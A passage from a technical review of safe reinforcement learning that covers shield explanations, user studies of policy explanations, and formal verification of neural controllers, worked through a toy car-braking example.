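This weakens the claim that the method produces the explanation automatically, since a person has already worked out which quantities matter. The explanation is still just as accurate, because the tree must match the shield in every state. If someone supplied a useless predicate, the tree would be larger but still correct. Good predicates give people meaningful quantities to reason with, such as stopping distance. Rieder and colleagues plan to generate predicates automatically, which would reduce the work but might produce quantities that mean nothing to the reader.

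### The policy behind the shield

Explaining a shield doesn't make the learned policy any more interpretable. In the car's 24 safe states the shield allows every action, so its rules can't explain why the car sped up, slowed down or never set off. In a critical state they can explain why the agent did not accelerate, but not why the agent braked when the shield also allowed it to keep its speed.

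Rieder and colleagues accept this limit. They want to explain only the safety of the system, and they keep the neural policy because it performs well in large environments. This is a reasonable choice for someone who wants to know whether the car can hit the wall, since the shield can override the policy. Explaining the shield may even be better than explaining the policy, because an accurate surrogate for a network that drives like tree B would show the car accelerating at (6, 2), which the shield prevents. But a passenger who asks why the journey is taking so long needs a different explanation.

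### Easier tools

Shields have had little use in practice, partly because they are hard to set up. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe two obstacles. Tempest, their group's program for computing shields, ran from the command line, so users had to read the table it produced into their own code. They also had to write the world model in PRISM, a specialised language. The new library TempestPy removes the first obstacle by connecting Tempest to Gymnasium, the standard Python interface for reinforcement learning environments. Users supply a model, a specification and a threshold, and the library applies the shield during training.

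MiniGridSafe addresses the second obstacle with a set of grid worlds, containing slippery tiles and hostile agents, for which it generates the PRISM model automatically. In one of these worlds, an agent had to reach a goal without slipping into lava. Without a shield, it learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. With a shield at thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, it earned a high reward early and fell in only a few times. These conditions are favourable because the model matches the environment by construction. For other environments, the user still has to write the model and a function that translates each observation into one of its states. TempestPy also must list every state explicitly, so it works only for small problems.

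### Cameras and continuous states

The methods so far assume that the shield receives the true state as input. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) study agents that use a neural network to interpret camera images. They start with an ordinary shield for the true state and use labelled images to estimate how often the network makes each mistake. Each estimate is an interval because the data are limited. As the agent moves, their shield tracks every probability distribution over the true state that fits these intervals and the observations so far. It allows an action only if the ordinary shield would probably allow it under all of these distributions.

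Suppose the car has speed 2 and is either 6 or 7 units from the wall, and accelerating is safe only if the distance is 7. In a worked example by Scarbro and Mangal with two possible states, the probability of the favourable state is initially between 0.4 and 0.6. After an observation that supports that state, the range becomes 0.54 to 0.87. If the required probability is 0.6, the shield still blocks the action because the lower bound is only 0.54.

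The guarantee covers a limited number of steps and holds only if the true error rates lie within the intervals, so unusual lighting could invalidate it. The calculation was also too slow for the largest model tested. A faster version based on sampling could handle larger models but has no such guarantee. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability*, address the size problem by splitting the model into parts and computing the parts' shields in parallel.

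A table cannot list every state when states are continuous. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) rounds each state to a point on a grid and looks up the safe actions there. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, work with continuous states and actions directly. They focus on realizability, the requirement that the shield never let the agent reach a state where no permitted action remains. A program that only checks whether the next action breaks a rule can violate this requirement. It would let tree B accelerate at (6, 2) and have no safe action to offer two steps later. Kim and colleagues describe the time needed to compute a safe alternative as an open problem.

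Rieder and colleagues' trees cannot be applied directly to these settings, because they describe a finite table whose rows are fully known states. A shield for a camera-guided car might block an action because the probability of being 7 units away could be as low as 0.54. A driver would find that reason harder to interpret than a stopping distance.

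## Whether explanations make agents safer

Rieder and colleagues left open whether people could use a shield's explanations to find errors in its world model. Researchers often claim that explaining a policy makes the agent safer, and that claim also depends on what people do with the explanation. Three things have to happen:

1. The explanation shows the policy's fault.
2. A person who reads the explanation recognises the fault.
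3. Someone repairs the agent or keeps it out of use.

Shefin, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *xSRL*, put the claim strongly, calling safety "a product of explainability". Their framework attempts all three steps.

### Whether the explanation shows the fault

xSRL combines an explanation of single decisions with an explanation of the whole policy. For single decisions, it trains two critics, which are networks that estimate Q-values, on a policy that has finished learning. One critic estimates future reward, and the other, Q_risk, estimates the discounted future cost of breaking safety constraints.

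xSRL uses an earlier method, CAPS, to draw a graph of the whole policy. Each node is a group of similar states with an English label, and the arrows show the agent's actions and where they lead. xSRL adds the critics' average values to the nodes.

The table shows this risk estimate for tree B's drive from (9, 0), with a cost of 1 for a crash and γ = 0.9. The last column gives the risk a shield would compute for the same action.

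| State | Tree B's action | Q_risk | Shield's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 0) | Accelerate | 0.66 | 0 |
| (8, 1) | Accelerate | 0.73 | 0 |
| (6, 2) | Accelerate | 0.81 | 1 |
| (3, 3) | Brake | 0.90 | 1 |
| (1, 2) | Brake | 1 | 1 |

Q_risk is high from the first step because it measures the risk if the car keeps following tree B. That makes it useful for deciding whether to let tree B drive at all, but it rises smoothly and does not single out the mistake at (6, 2). The shield's risk jumps there because it is calculated for the safest possible driving after each action, so it would be more useful to an engineer looking for the fault.

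These values are exact, whereas xSRL estimates them. Shefin and colleagues checked their graphs on a simulated robot that has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The graph predicted an ordinary agent's actions 63.4% of the time, but only about a third of the time for three agents with added safety methods. The error in the risk values ranged from 33% to 63% across the five agents tested. The paper's introduction gives it as less than 33.5%, which is true of only one of them.

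As with reward decomposition, an explanation based on the agent's own estimates can miss a fault if those estimates are wrong. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, show people how a policy acts in its *critical states*, where the choice of action matters most. By one of their definitions, a state is critical if

max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t

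where t is a threshold. At (6, 2), tree B's highest true Q-value is 2.9 and the average is 0.2, so the difference is 2.7. If the agent has not learned about the crash, it values accelerating at 4.8, and the difference falls to 4.8 − 2.9 = 1.9. With a threshold of 2, the state then drops out of the explanation, because of the same error that makes the agent accelerate there. A reader would have to notice that it was missing.

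### Whether people recognise it

People seem to be bad at noticing what an explanation leaves out. In Huang and colleagues' first experiment, 72 participants in six groups either saw critical states from a policy for Pong, with at most one planted error, or were told only that the policy won 95% of the time. Participants trusted the policy significantly less if it took a wrong action in a critical state. Those who saw a set with an important state left out did not rate the policy significantly lower, although they tended to take control somewhat more often.

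The second experiment supports the argument better. Sixty people judged two neural policies for highway driving, one of which had trained for less than a third as long as the other. The two crashed at similar rates, about once every 640 and 700 steps, but the less trained policy failed in a few simple situations that the other could handle. Some participants saw ten critical states from each policy, and others saw a one-minute drive or ten random states. Only those who saw critical states were significantly more willing to take control from the less trained policy than from the other.

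The choice of scene also mattered in a larger experiment, reported in *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), in which 280 participants corrected an agent's moves in a grid world. The system then proposed a new policy that agreed with the corrections, and most participants could accept or reject it. Some saw the old and new policies side by side on the board they had just corrected. When the new policy was worse overall, they made the right choice only 42.0% of the time. Others saw the two policies on a board where their scores differed most, and they were right 72.7% of the time.

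This is a large effect, but the system needed the reward function to find that board. With it, the system could also average both policies' scores over many boards and reject the harmful update without human input. Showing people the contrast is more valuable when they care about something the score leaves out, a case the experiment did not test.

Spotting an unexpected fault is harder than comparing two policies. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) had 124 people with no AI training follow an agent through 14 decisions in a strategy game. Participants saw saliency maps, bars showing each part of the expected reward, both, or neither. Those who saw both described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither.

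The agent's value estimates had a fault. They included penalties for harming its own side even when it attacked enemies, because it had sometimes attacked friends at random during training. Only eight participants pointed this out, all of whom had seen the reward bars. The bars probably helped, but most people who saw them still missed the fault.

More explanation was not always better. At three of the 14 decisions, participants who saw both kinds of explanation were the worst at predicting the agent's next move, and those who saw neither were the best. A longer account of the experiment, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020), reports that the combination took disproportionate mental effort. In a smaller study, *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 participants answered questions about how several agents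 coordinated, and did better with a single summary than with a separate graph for each agent.

Shefin and colleagues tested xSRL on 270 people, with 30 in each of nine groups. Each group saw one of three kinds of explanation and an agent with one of three safety patches. Participants watched videos of the agent succeeding, failing under attack, and succeeding under attack with the patch. They then answered questions about what the agent would do, why, and whether it would reach the goal safely. They also judged which of two agents was safer. The last column of the table is the average over the three patches.

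| Explanation | Correct answers, unpatched agents | Correct answers, patched agents | Chose the safer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critics' values only | 48.1% | 68.9% | 70.0% |
| Policy graph only | 60.4% | 73.7% | 84.4% |
| xSRL (both) | 60.4% | 77.4% | 81.1% |

The graph clearly helped more than the critics' values alone. With one of the patches, only 40% of participants who saw the values alone chose the safer agent, which is worse than guessing. Adding the values to the graph did not improve answers about the unpatched agents, where recognising danger matters most. Every group saw the videos and received some explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether any explanation was better than none.

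### Trust that the agent has not earned

Explanations can also make people less watchful. Huang and colleagues found in their driving experiment that participants who had seen critical states were less likely than the other groups to take control in dangerous situations, whichever policy was driving. They count this extra trust as a benefit, along with the ability to tell the policies apart. But both policies crashed regularly. People who supervise a bad policy less closely after seeing an explanation may prevent fewer crashes, even if they know that another policy is better.

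Some studies treat higher trust as a success in itself. In *Why?* (2021), for example, participants rated visual explanations above text for increasing their trust in the agent. Such a rating would be just as high if the agent did not deserve the trust.

Explanations do not always increase trust, however. In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) gave 231 people the rules of a simulated self-driving car as a decision tree, a program or one of two kinds of text. No format significantly changed trust. People found a simplified text more useful than the tree, but those given the tree predicted the car's behaviour better, with over one more correct answer out of four than those given either text. People with little computer science experience, though, gained more from the simplified text.

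Ratings are a poor substitute for testing what people have learned. Pierson, in *The Impact of Different Summaries as Reinforcement Learning Explanations on Human Performance*, asked 232 people about agents that play Ms. Pac-Man, including what risks the agents faced. People gave more correct answers with explanations built from recorded data than with video summaries, but their reported trust did not reflect how well they did. In *From Actions to Words*, by Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026), 75.5% of participants preferred summaries written by a language model to demonstrations, which is good evidence that people like the summaries, but not that they can use them to find an agent's faults. Even correctly predicting an agent's action is weak evidence that someone has found a fault, since a reader of tree B can predict the acceleration at (6, 2) without foreseeing the crash.

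People may also not read the explanation at all. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found that many participants spent little time on the explanations that came with an AI system's advice on decisions. The experiment did not involve reinforcement learning, but a busy operator supervising a robot could easily do the same.

### Finding and patching weaknesses under attack

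Once someone has found a fault, repairing it can be simple. The engineers who traced the *Naraka: Bladepoint* bots' hesitation to a faulty input only had to fix a bug. xSRL is meant for weaknesses in the policy itself, and it looks for them by attacking the agent:

1. Record 500 runs and draw the graph.
2. Find the states where the agent's chosen action has a Q_risk above a threshold.
3. Run the agent 500 more times, forcing it to take harmful actions in some of those states.
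4. Draw a second graph and compare the two.

When Shefin and colleagues attacked an unprotected agent in half of the risky states, its safety score fell by about 72%. Their patch works like a shield. Whenever Q_risk is above a threshold, a separate policy trained only for safety chooses the action. With the best safety policy they tried, the attack had little effect.

Unlike the shields that Rieder and colleagues explain, this patch has not been proven safe, and its effect depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.75, it would stop tree B from accelerating at (6, 2), just in time. At 0.7, it would intervene one step earlier, at (8, 1), which is unnecessary but harmless. At 0.85, it would not intervene until (3, 3), when the car can no longer avoid the wall. Shefin and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold by testing it in each environment.

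The patch makes the agent safer, but it is less clear that the explanation does. The risk critic triggers the patch, and the safety policy chooses the action, whether anyone looks at the graph or not. A developer might learn from the graph that the agent needs a patch, but the participants in the user study did not repair anything.

### Retraining without a human reader

A program can use an explanation directly, without a person reading it. *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trains a second network, the mask, to find the steps that matter most to an agent's final reward. At each step the mask either leaves the agent's action alone or replaces it with a random one. It learns to replace as many actions as it can while keeping the total reward close to the original. The steps it leaves alone are the critical ones, and the agent can resume training from them.

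Training only from critical states has a drawback, which Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe in *RICE*. The agent sees too little variety and overfits. Their remedy is to draw each starting state s from a mixture:

μ(s) = β × d(s) + (1 − β) × ρ(s)

Here d is the distribution of critical states, ρ is the distribution of ordinary starting states, and β sets the balance between them. The agent also earns a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. In four simulated control tasks and four applications, including driving and cyber defence, the method raised the agent's reward more than earlier retraining methods. It also did better than restarting from randomly chosen states, which suggests that the explanation contributed.

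RICE also simplifies how the mask is trained. The new mask is trained to maximise the reward of the partly randomised agent, plus a bonus for each action it replaces. This assumes that, in every state, a random action is on average no better than the policy's own action. The assumption is reasonable for most states of a trained agent, but it can fail if the policy has a serious fault. At (6, 2), a random action is worth 0.2 on average, while tree B's acceleration is worth −3.3. Replacing the acceleration therefore increases the mask's objective, so the mask marks the fatal decision as unimportant.

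At (3, 3), by contrast, a random action is worth −9 on average and tree B's braking −7. If the bonus is small, the mask keeps the braking rather than replacing it with a random action, and so marks (3, 3) as critical, even though retraining from there cannot prevent the crash. The original StateMask objective avoids this particular problem because it penalises any change in reward, even an improvement. With RICE, the car could still learn to avoid the crash from its ordinary starting states, but the explanation would not have helped.

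Both methods also aim to increase reward, which is not the same as making the agent safer. If the penalty for a crash is only 1 point, for example, successful retraining could teach the car to crash more often.

### Which step has support

The second step has the most direct support. People can tell a worse policy from a better one when shown the right scenes, but they often miss faults they have to find on their own. The first step depends heavily on the method, since an explanation built from the agent's own estimates can hide the agent's worst mistakes. For the third step, there is good evidence that programs can use explanations to improve agents, but much less that people do.

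None of these experiments tests the whole argument. To do that, researchers could give two groups of developers the same faulty agent and the same amount of time to repair it. One group would get explanations, and the other would get only ordinary test runs. The researchers would then count how often the repaired agents crash.

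## Proving a property of a neural policy

Counting crashes in test runs would show which group of developers had repaired the agent better, but it would miss any crash that didn't occur in those runs. Formal verification covers every input in a stated range. Most verification tools for neural policies check one decision at a time, but a proof that the car never hits the wall also has to account for how the car moves.

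### The verification query

Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023), in *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, define a verification query as a triple ⟨P, N, Q⟩. N is the network, P is a condition on its input x, and Q is a condition on its output N(x). The verifier looks for an input that satisfies

P(x) and Q(N(x))

Q usually describes a bad outcome. If an input that P allows leads to that outcome, the result is SAT (satisfiable), and the input is a counterexample to the property. If no such input exists, the result is UNSAT (unsatisfiable), and the property holds.

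Here is a network small enough to check by hand. Its building block is the ReLU, a unit that passes on a positive input unchanged and otherwise returns 0. The network computes a score from the distance,

f(d) = ReLU(d − 6) − ReLU(d − 7) − 0.5

and the car accelerates if the score is positive and brakes if it is not. The score is −0.5 at distances up to 6 and 0.5 from 7 onwards, so the network chooses the same action as tree A in all forty states.

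To prove that the car accelerates at every distance from 7 to 10, an engineer sets P to 7 ≤ d ≤ 10 and Q to f(d) ≤ 0. The result should be UNSAT. To check that the car never accelerates at shorter distances, the engineer might set P to 1 ≤ d ≤ 6.9 and Q to f(d) > 0. The result is SAT, with d = 6.8 as a possible counterexample, because f(6.8) = 0.8 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.3. P should exclude this input for the toy car, which stops only at whole distances and so never receives it, but include it for a real car with a distance sensor.

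A single counterexample doesn't show how much of the input range violates the property. Here the network accelerates for distances between 6.5 and 6.9, about 7% of the range. Marzari and colleagues needed this information for the aquatic drone, so they used a probabilistic method to list the unsafe regions before deployment.

### Solving a query exactly

Every ReLU is either on and copies its input, or off and returns 0. Once a solver fixes which units are on, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can quickly find a bad input or show that there is none.

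Suppose the car's score f(d) also sets the throttle and must stay below 1 at every distance d from 1 to 10. Q is then f(d) ≥ 1, and there are four cases.

| ReLU(d − 6) | ReLU(d − 7) | Distances | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 1 to 6 | −0.5 |
| On | Off | 6 to 7 | d − 6.5, at most 0.5 |
| On | On | 7 to 10 | 0.5 |
| Off | On | None | – |

The score never reaches 1, so the result is UNSAT. A network with n units has up to 2ⁿ cases, so 300 units can give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A practical solver has to avoid checking nearly all of them individually.

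Reluplex, the 2017 solver that Katz and colleagues tested on the ACAS Xu networks, puts off splitting into cases for as long as possible. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming, in these steps:

1. Treat the input and the output of each ReLU as separate variables, and ignore the link between them.
2. Find values that satisfy all the linear constraints. If there are none, this case contains no bad input.
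3. Look for a ReLU whose output does not match its input, and adjust one of the two values.
4. If the same unit keeps needing adjustment, split it into an "on" case and an "off" case.

Many units never need step 4. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, also handles other piecewise-linear functions and can divide a query among several processors.

### Why the problem is NP-complete

The problem is NP-complete, so no solver can be expected to avoid the cases every time. NP-complete means that a proposed solution is quick to check and that the problem is at least as hard as any other with this property. Here, given the on-off pattern of a bad input, one linear program confirms it.

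The usual proof of the second point translates 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, into a query about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", and the task is to choose true (1) or false (0) for each variable so that every clause holds. This clause fails only if x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0, and the unit

ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃)

returns 1 in that case and 0 for every other choice of truth values. The formula therefore holds when all such units return 0. A network also accepts fractions, so the query has to rule them out. Between 0 and 1, the expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero only at the two ends, so the query requires it to be zero for every variable. A bad input then exists exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast algorithm for all verification queries would also solve 3-SAT fast, and with it every other problem in NP.

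*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a benchmark built on a translation of this kind. It contains 100 random formulas with up to 100 variables, and half of the formulas have a solution. Four tools solved all 100. NP-completeness describes the worst case, so a solver may still do well on the queries engineers care about.

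### Bounds and branching

The most successful tools start by bounding the output, and split into cases only if the bounds are too loose. The simplest bounds are intervals. For d from 7 to 10, ReLU(d − 6) lies between 1 and 4, and ReLU(d − 7) lies between 0 and 3. The score therefore lies between 1 − 3 − 0.5 = −2.5 and 4 − 0 − 0.5 = 3.5. This range includes both negative and positive values, so it does not show whether the car accelerates.

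The bounds are loose because they treat the two units as unrelated. The lower bound combines a distance of 7 in one unit with a distance of 10 in the other. A verifier that keeps d as a symbol avoids this. Both units are on throughout the range, so the score is

(d − 6) − (d − 7) − 0.5 = 0.5

The distance cancels out, which proves that the car accelerates at every distance from 7 to 10.

This is harder when a unit may be either on or off. If its input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the verifier can enclose the ReLU between two straight lines:

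αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

where α is any number from 0 to 1. In the throttle query, d runs from 1 to 10 and both units are uncertain. Intervals give an upper bound of 3.5 for the score. The straight lines give 2.17 with the best choice of α, which is 4/9. The engineer needs a bound below 1, so the verifier branches on ReLU(d − 7). If that unit is on, d is at least 7 and the score is exactly 0.5. If it is off, d is at most 7, the upper line for ReLU(d − 6) never exceeds 1, and the score is again at most 0.5. Two branches finish the proof, without splitting the other unit.

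The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, works this way. It tunes α by gradient ascent, branches where the bounds are inconclusive, and processes many branches at once on a graphics processor.

### From one decision to many

None of these proofs shows that the car is safe. If an engineer replaces 6 and 7 in the network with 5 and 6, the network copies tree B. A verifier can then prove just as easily that the car brakes at every distance up to 5, but the car still crashes from (9, 0). A query about one decision helps only if someone already knows the right decision.

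**Unrolling** extends a query to several decisions. Bassan and colleagues describe how to copy the network k times and add constraints that link each copy's input to the state that follows from the previous action. This produces one large network that an ordinary verifier can handle. For tree B's network, a four-copy query finds no crash from any standing start, and a five-copy query finds the drive from nine. An unrolled query covers only k steps, and the verifier's work grows quickly with k, because five copies of even this tiny network have ten ReLUs and up to 1,024 on-off patterns.

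**Reachability analysis** follows a set of states forward, one step at a time. These sets often can't be computed exactly. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, note that no algorithm can always compute them exactly for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches. Tools therefore compute somewhat larger sets that contain the exact ones. If the larger sets include no crash states, the real system can't crash, but if they do include one, the result is inconclusive.

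Suppose a tool starts with all ten standing starts under tree A and describes the states after each step by one box, a range of distances and a range of speeds. After two steps the box covers distances 1 to 8 and speeds 0 to 2. It includes (1, 2), where a crash is certain, so the tool can't prove that the car is safe. But no drive passes through (1, 2) at that point, because every car with speed 2 is between 5 and 7 units from the wall. If the tool keeps a separate box for each speed, the false alarm disappears. After six steps every car is at rest between 1 and 6 units from the wall, and the next step changes nothing, so the proof extends from six steps to all future time. Kresse and colleagues call this an inductive fixed point.

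Manganaris and colleagues report that early tools for neural controllers often had large errors of this sort. One of them, Verisig, translated the network into a form that an existing reachability tool, Flow\*, could analyse together with the environment.

**Probabilistic model checking** suits environments that involve chance. A policy that always takes the same action in a given state removes the choice from the decision problem, so only chance remains. The probability p(s) of an eventual crash from state s then follows from a set of linear equations,

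p(s) = Σ P(s, π(s), s′) × p(s′)

where π(s) is the policy's action, p is 1 after a crash and 0 once the car has stopped for good. This differs from the risk that a shield uses, which assumes the safest possible actions. The program only has to run the network once in each state, so the size of the network hardly matters. The number of states does.

Suppose the car's brakes fail one time in ten, leaving the speed unchanged for that step. Under tree A, a car at (1, 1) crashes with probability 0.1. At (2, 2) the probability is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19, and at (4, 3) it is 0.9 × 0.19 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.271. Every drive from ten units passes through (4, 3), so 27% of those drives end in a crash. Only 0.2% of drives from nine units do, because the car starts braking at (6, 2), where it has more distance than it needs to stop.

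### An invariant for the car

Following states forward is unnecessary if someone can find an inductive invariant, a set of safe states that the system never leaves. For the car under tree A, this set consists of the states with

d > 0 and d > v(v − 1)/2

The first condition is the specification. The second is the shield's condition for allowing the car to brake, so it means that the car still has room to stop. The set contains 36 of the forty states, all except the four doomed ones. The proof has three parts:

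1. **Start.** From a standing start, v = 0 and d is at least 1, so both conditions hold.
2. **Braking, when d is at most 6.** If the car is moving, its new speed is v − 1 and its new distance is d − (v − 1). The room it needs also falls by v − 1, from v(v − 1)/2 to (v − 1)(v − 2)/2. Both sides of the inequality shrink by the same amount, so it still holds. A stationary car stays where it is.
3. **Accelerating, when d is at least 7.** The new speed v′ is at most 3. Moving v′ units and then stopping takes v′(v′ + 1)/2 units, which is at most 6, and the car has at least 7.

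So the car never hits the wall, however long it drives. Unlike the ten traces from standing starts, this proof covers all 36 states and would work on a road of any length.

Tree B fails in part 3 because it also accelerates at distance 6. From (6, 2) the car moves to (3, 3), which violates the second condition because 3 > 3 is false. The car has therefore left the set two steps before the crash.

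The invariant also completes the proof for the neural copy of tree A. Part 3 holds for any action, since no action takes the speed above 3. The proof needs only one fact about the network, that it brakes at every distance from 1 to 6. Both ReLUs are off in that range, so interval bounds alone give a score of −0.5. This easy query about a single decision, together with some arithmetic about the car's motion, proves that the closed loop is safe.

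*Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) applies inductive invariants to larger systems. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) uses a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions.

When a proof fails, the reachable sets can help repair the policy. Kresse and colleagues' method, ReachECO, looks for a different action at the point of failure and goes back one step whenever no action works. For tree B's drive from nine, it would try (1, 2) and (3, 3) without success, and then find that braking at (6, 2) avoids the crash. If the policy stores a separate action for each state, the repair changes only the action at (6, 2). Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure always finishes and that any repair it returns passes the safety check up to the horizon analysed. In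 tests, they repaired unsafe controllers for cruise control, spacecraft docking and a car moving in two dimensions. The method needs controllers that divide the states into finitely many cells, so it does not apply directly to an ordinary neural network.

### Certificates

An invariant for a realistic system is seldom this easy to guess. Engineers often look instead for a certificate, a function whose values prove the property.

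A *barrier certificate* is a function of the state that proves a policy safe. It is positive in every starting state, zero or negative in every unsafe state, and never goes from positive to zero or below in one step. For the car, B(d, v) = d − v(v − 1)/2 is a barrier certificate under tree A. It is not one under tree B, because a single step takes the car from (6, 2), where B is 5, to (3, 3), where B is 0.

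A *Lyapunov function* proves that a system eventually reaches its target, because the function's value falls at every step until then. For tree A, the target is a car at rest no more than 6 units from the wall, and V(d, v) = 2d + v works. While the car accelerates, the distance falls by at least 1 and the speed rises by at most 1, so V falls. While it brakes, the speed falls and the distance does not rise, so V falls again. On the drive that starts 10 units from the wall, V takes the values 20, 19, 16, 11, 6, 3 and 2. The Lyapunov function proves that the car eventually stops, in addition to the barrier certificate's guarantee that it never crashes.

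For harder problems, researchers train a second neural network as the certificate. Training doesn't guarantee that this network meets the conditions, so a verifier has to check them for every state. One benchmark in the 2026 competition, *cersyve*, combines the policy, the certificate and the equations of motion into a single network with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. The systems have two to six state variables. Three tools settled all 12 queries, proving six certificates correct and finding counterexamples to the other six.

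Another benchmark concerns the stability of a neural controller for a drone that moves in a vertical plane. Two tools settled all 80 queries, proving 68 and finding counterexamples for 12. No other tool proved any. To keep the problem manageable, the benchmark's designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small neural network trained to approximate them. The proofs therefore apply to the approximation, and a proof for the drone would also need a bound on the approximation's error.

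### What verifiers can handle

The ACAS Xu networks have been the standard test since Reluplex. Each of the 45 networks has 300 ReLUs in six layers, five inputs that describe two aircraft, and five possible turn advisories. The benchmark has 186 queries. Ladner and colleagues report that the original solving times ranged from seconds to days, and that some queries never finished. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per query, and α,β-CROWN needed less than two seconds for many of them.

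Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported eight teams in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Thirteen tools entered the competition in 2026. The main track had 3,373 queries, mostly about image classifiers and other networks that are not policies. α,β-CROWN solved 94% of them. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, came second with 92%.

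How hard a network is to verify depends on its type and the range of inputs as well as its size, so size alone is a poor predictor. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 queries about an image classifier with 138 million parameters, which allowed changes to anywhere from one pixel to all of them. But it solved only 123 of 200 queries about two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each.

Closed-loop verification is much further behind. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools on 12 systems with neural controllers, none of which has more than about a thousand neurons.

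| System | Hidden layers | Tools with a proof | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 of 20 neurons | 4 | 0.12 to 3.2 seconds |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 2 of 64 | 2 | 2 and 7 minutes |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 2 of 64 | 4 | 2 to 33 seconds |
| Quadrotor | 3 of 64 | 2 | 33 seconds and 58 minutes |
| Spacecraft docking | 2 of 256 | 0 | – |

In the cruise-control test, the car in front suddenly slows down, and the proof shows that the car behind keeps a safe distance for the next five seconds. The proof covers infinitely many drives because the starting positions and speeds can take any value within small ranges.

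Reinforcement learning produced the controllers for navigation and docking. The two navigation controllers have the same structure, but one learned from sets of possible states instead of single states. As a result, CORA, one of the tools, completed the proof for that controller about 180 times faster than for the other. Training policies to be easier to verify may therefore help more than waiting for faster verifiers.

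The docking spacecraft must keep its speed below a limit that depends on its distance from the target. It seems to do so in simulation, but the computed sets grow too large for a proof. JuliaReach, another of the tools, completed the proof only when the range of starting speeds was halved. Sasaki and colleagues mainly blame the speed limit's curved shape, since both the controller and the motion are fairly simple. Overall, the results barely changed from 2025, although JuliaReach cut its time for one proof from 40 minutes to 14.

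The same report includes VerticalCAS, a closed-loop system related to ACAS Xu that advises a pilot to climb or descend. It uses nine networks, each with five layers of 20 units. The tools tested four initial vertical speeds. The aircraft stays clear of the other aircraft in two of the four cases if the pilot always responds with the middle acceleration that the advice allows, but in only one if the pilot always chooses the worst. Each network is small enough for any modern verifier, but the failures appear only over a series of advisories and depend on how the pilot responds.

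### What a proof assumes

A closed-loop proof relies on a model of the environment, and the details of that model can reverse the result. Sasaki and colleagues describe a pendulum controller that updates its output every 0.05 seconds. Three tools proved that it meets its specification, while a fourth, immrax, treated the controller as reacting continuously and found that it fails. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists correct and useful abstractions of the learning environment among the open challenges for verifying reinforcement learning. A proof about a single decision avoids this problem only by leaving out the environment.

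A proof covers only the property, range of inputs and length of time in its specification. The cruise-control result doesn't apply to the sixth second, or to a car that starts slightly outside the specified ranges. The format of a query can also limit which properties engineers can state. Until 2026, the competition's standard format could not express a property that compares two runs of the same network, but a new version can.

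Most proofs treat the network's numbers as exact, but computers round them. The toy network's score is 0.5 or −0.5 at every whole distance, so a small rounding error can't change the car's action. At a distance of 6.5, the score is exactly 0, and an error in the last digit could make the car accelerate. Ladner and colleagues faced this problem when they checked counterexamples, so they ran every one in the same software and put those that failed by no more than 0.0001 in a separate category. They note that the same input might still give a different result on another system.

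**The verifier.** Verifiers are complex programs and have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample. Most of these answers came from a single tool that wrote out its counterexamples incorrectly, but even α,β-CROWN gave one. A false proof is harder to detect than a false counterexample, which anyone can test by running the network. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, many more than α,β-CROWN did. The benchmark's designers had removed most queries with known counterexamples, so the results can't show whether ACT was right. The organisers hope eventually to require every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

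A correct proof may not explain the policy. The invariant for the car happens to be informative because it contains the stopping distance. But a verifier that rules out thousands of branches returns only UNSAT, and a neural certificate is as hard to read as the policy it certifies.

The car's proof also uses only the fact that the policy brakes at every distance up to 6. It holds whatever the policy does in the 16 states farther out, so it covers 3¹⁶, or about 43 million, policies. A passenger therefore can't learn from the proof why this car drives the way it does.

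## Whether readable policies are easier to verify

A proof may not explain a policy, but a readable policy might make the proof easier to find. The car's proof was short partly because tree A has only two cases, braking and accelerating. Researchers often give this as a reason to prefer decision trees or short programs to neural networks when safety matters. The argument has three premises:

1. A structured policy can perform as well as a neural network.
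2. Its structure makes proofs about it cheap.
3. The proof covers the policy that controls the agent.

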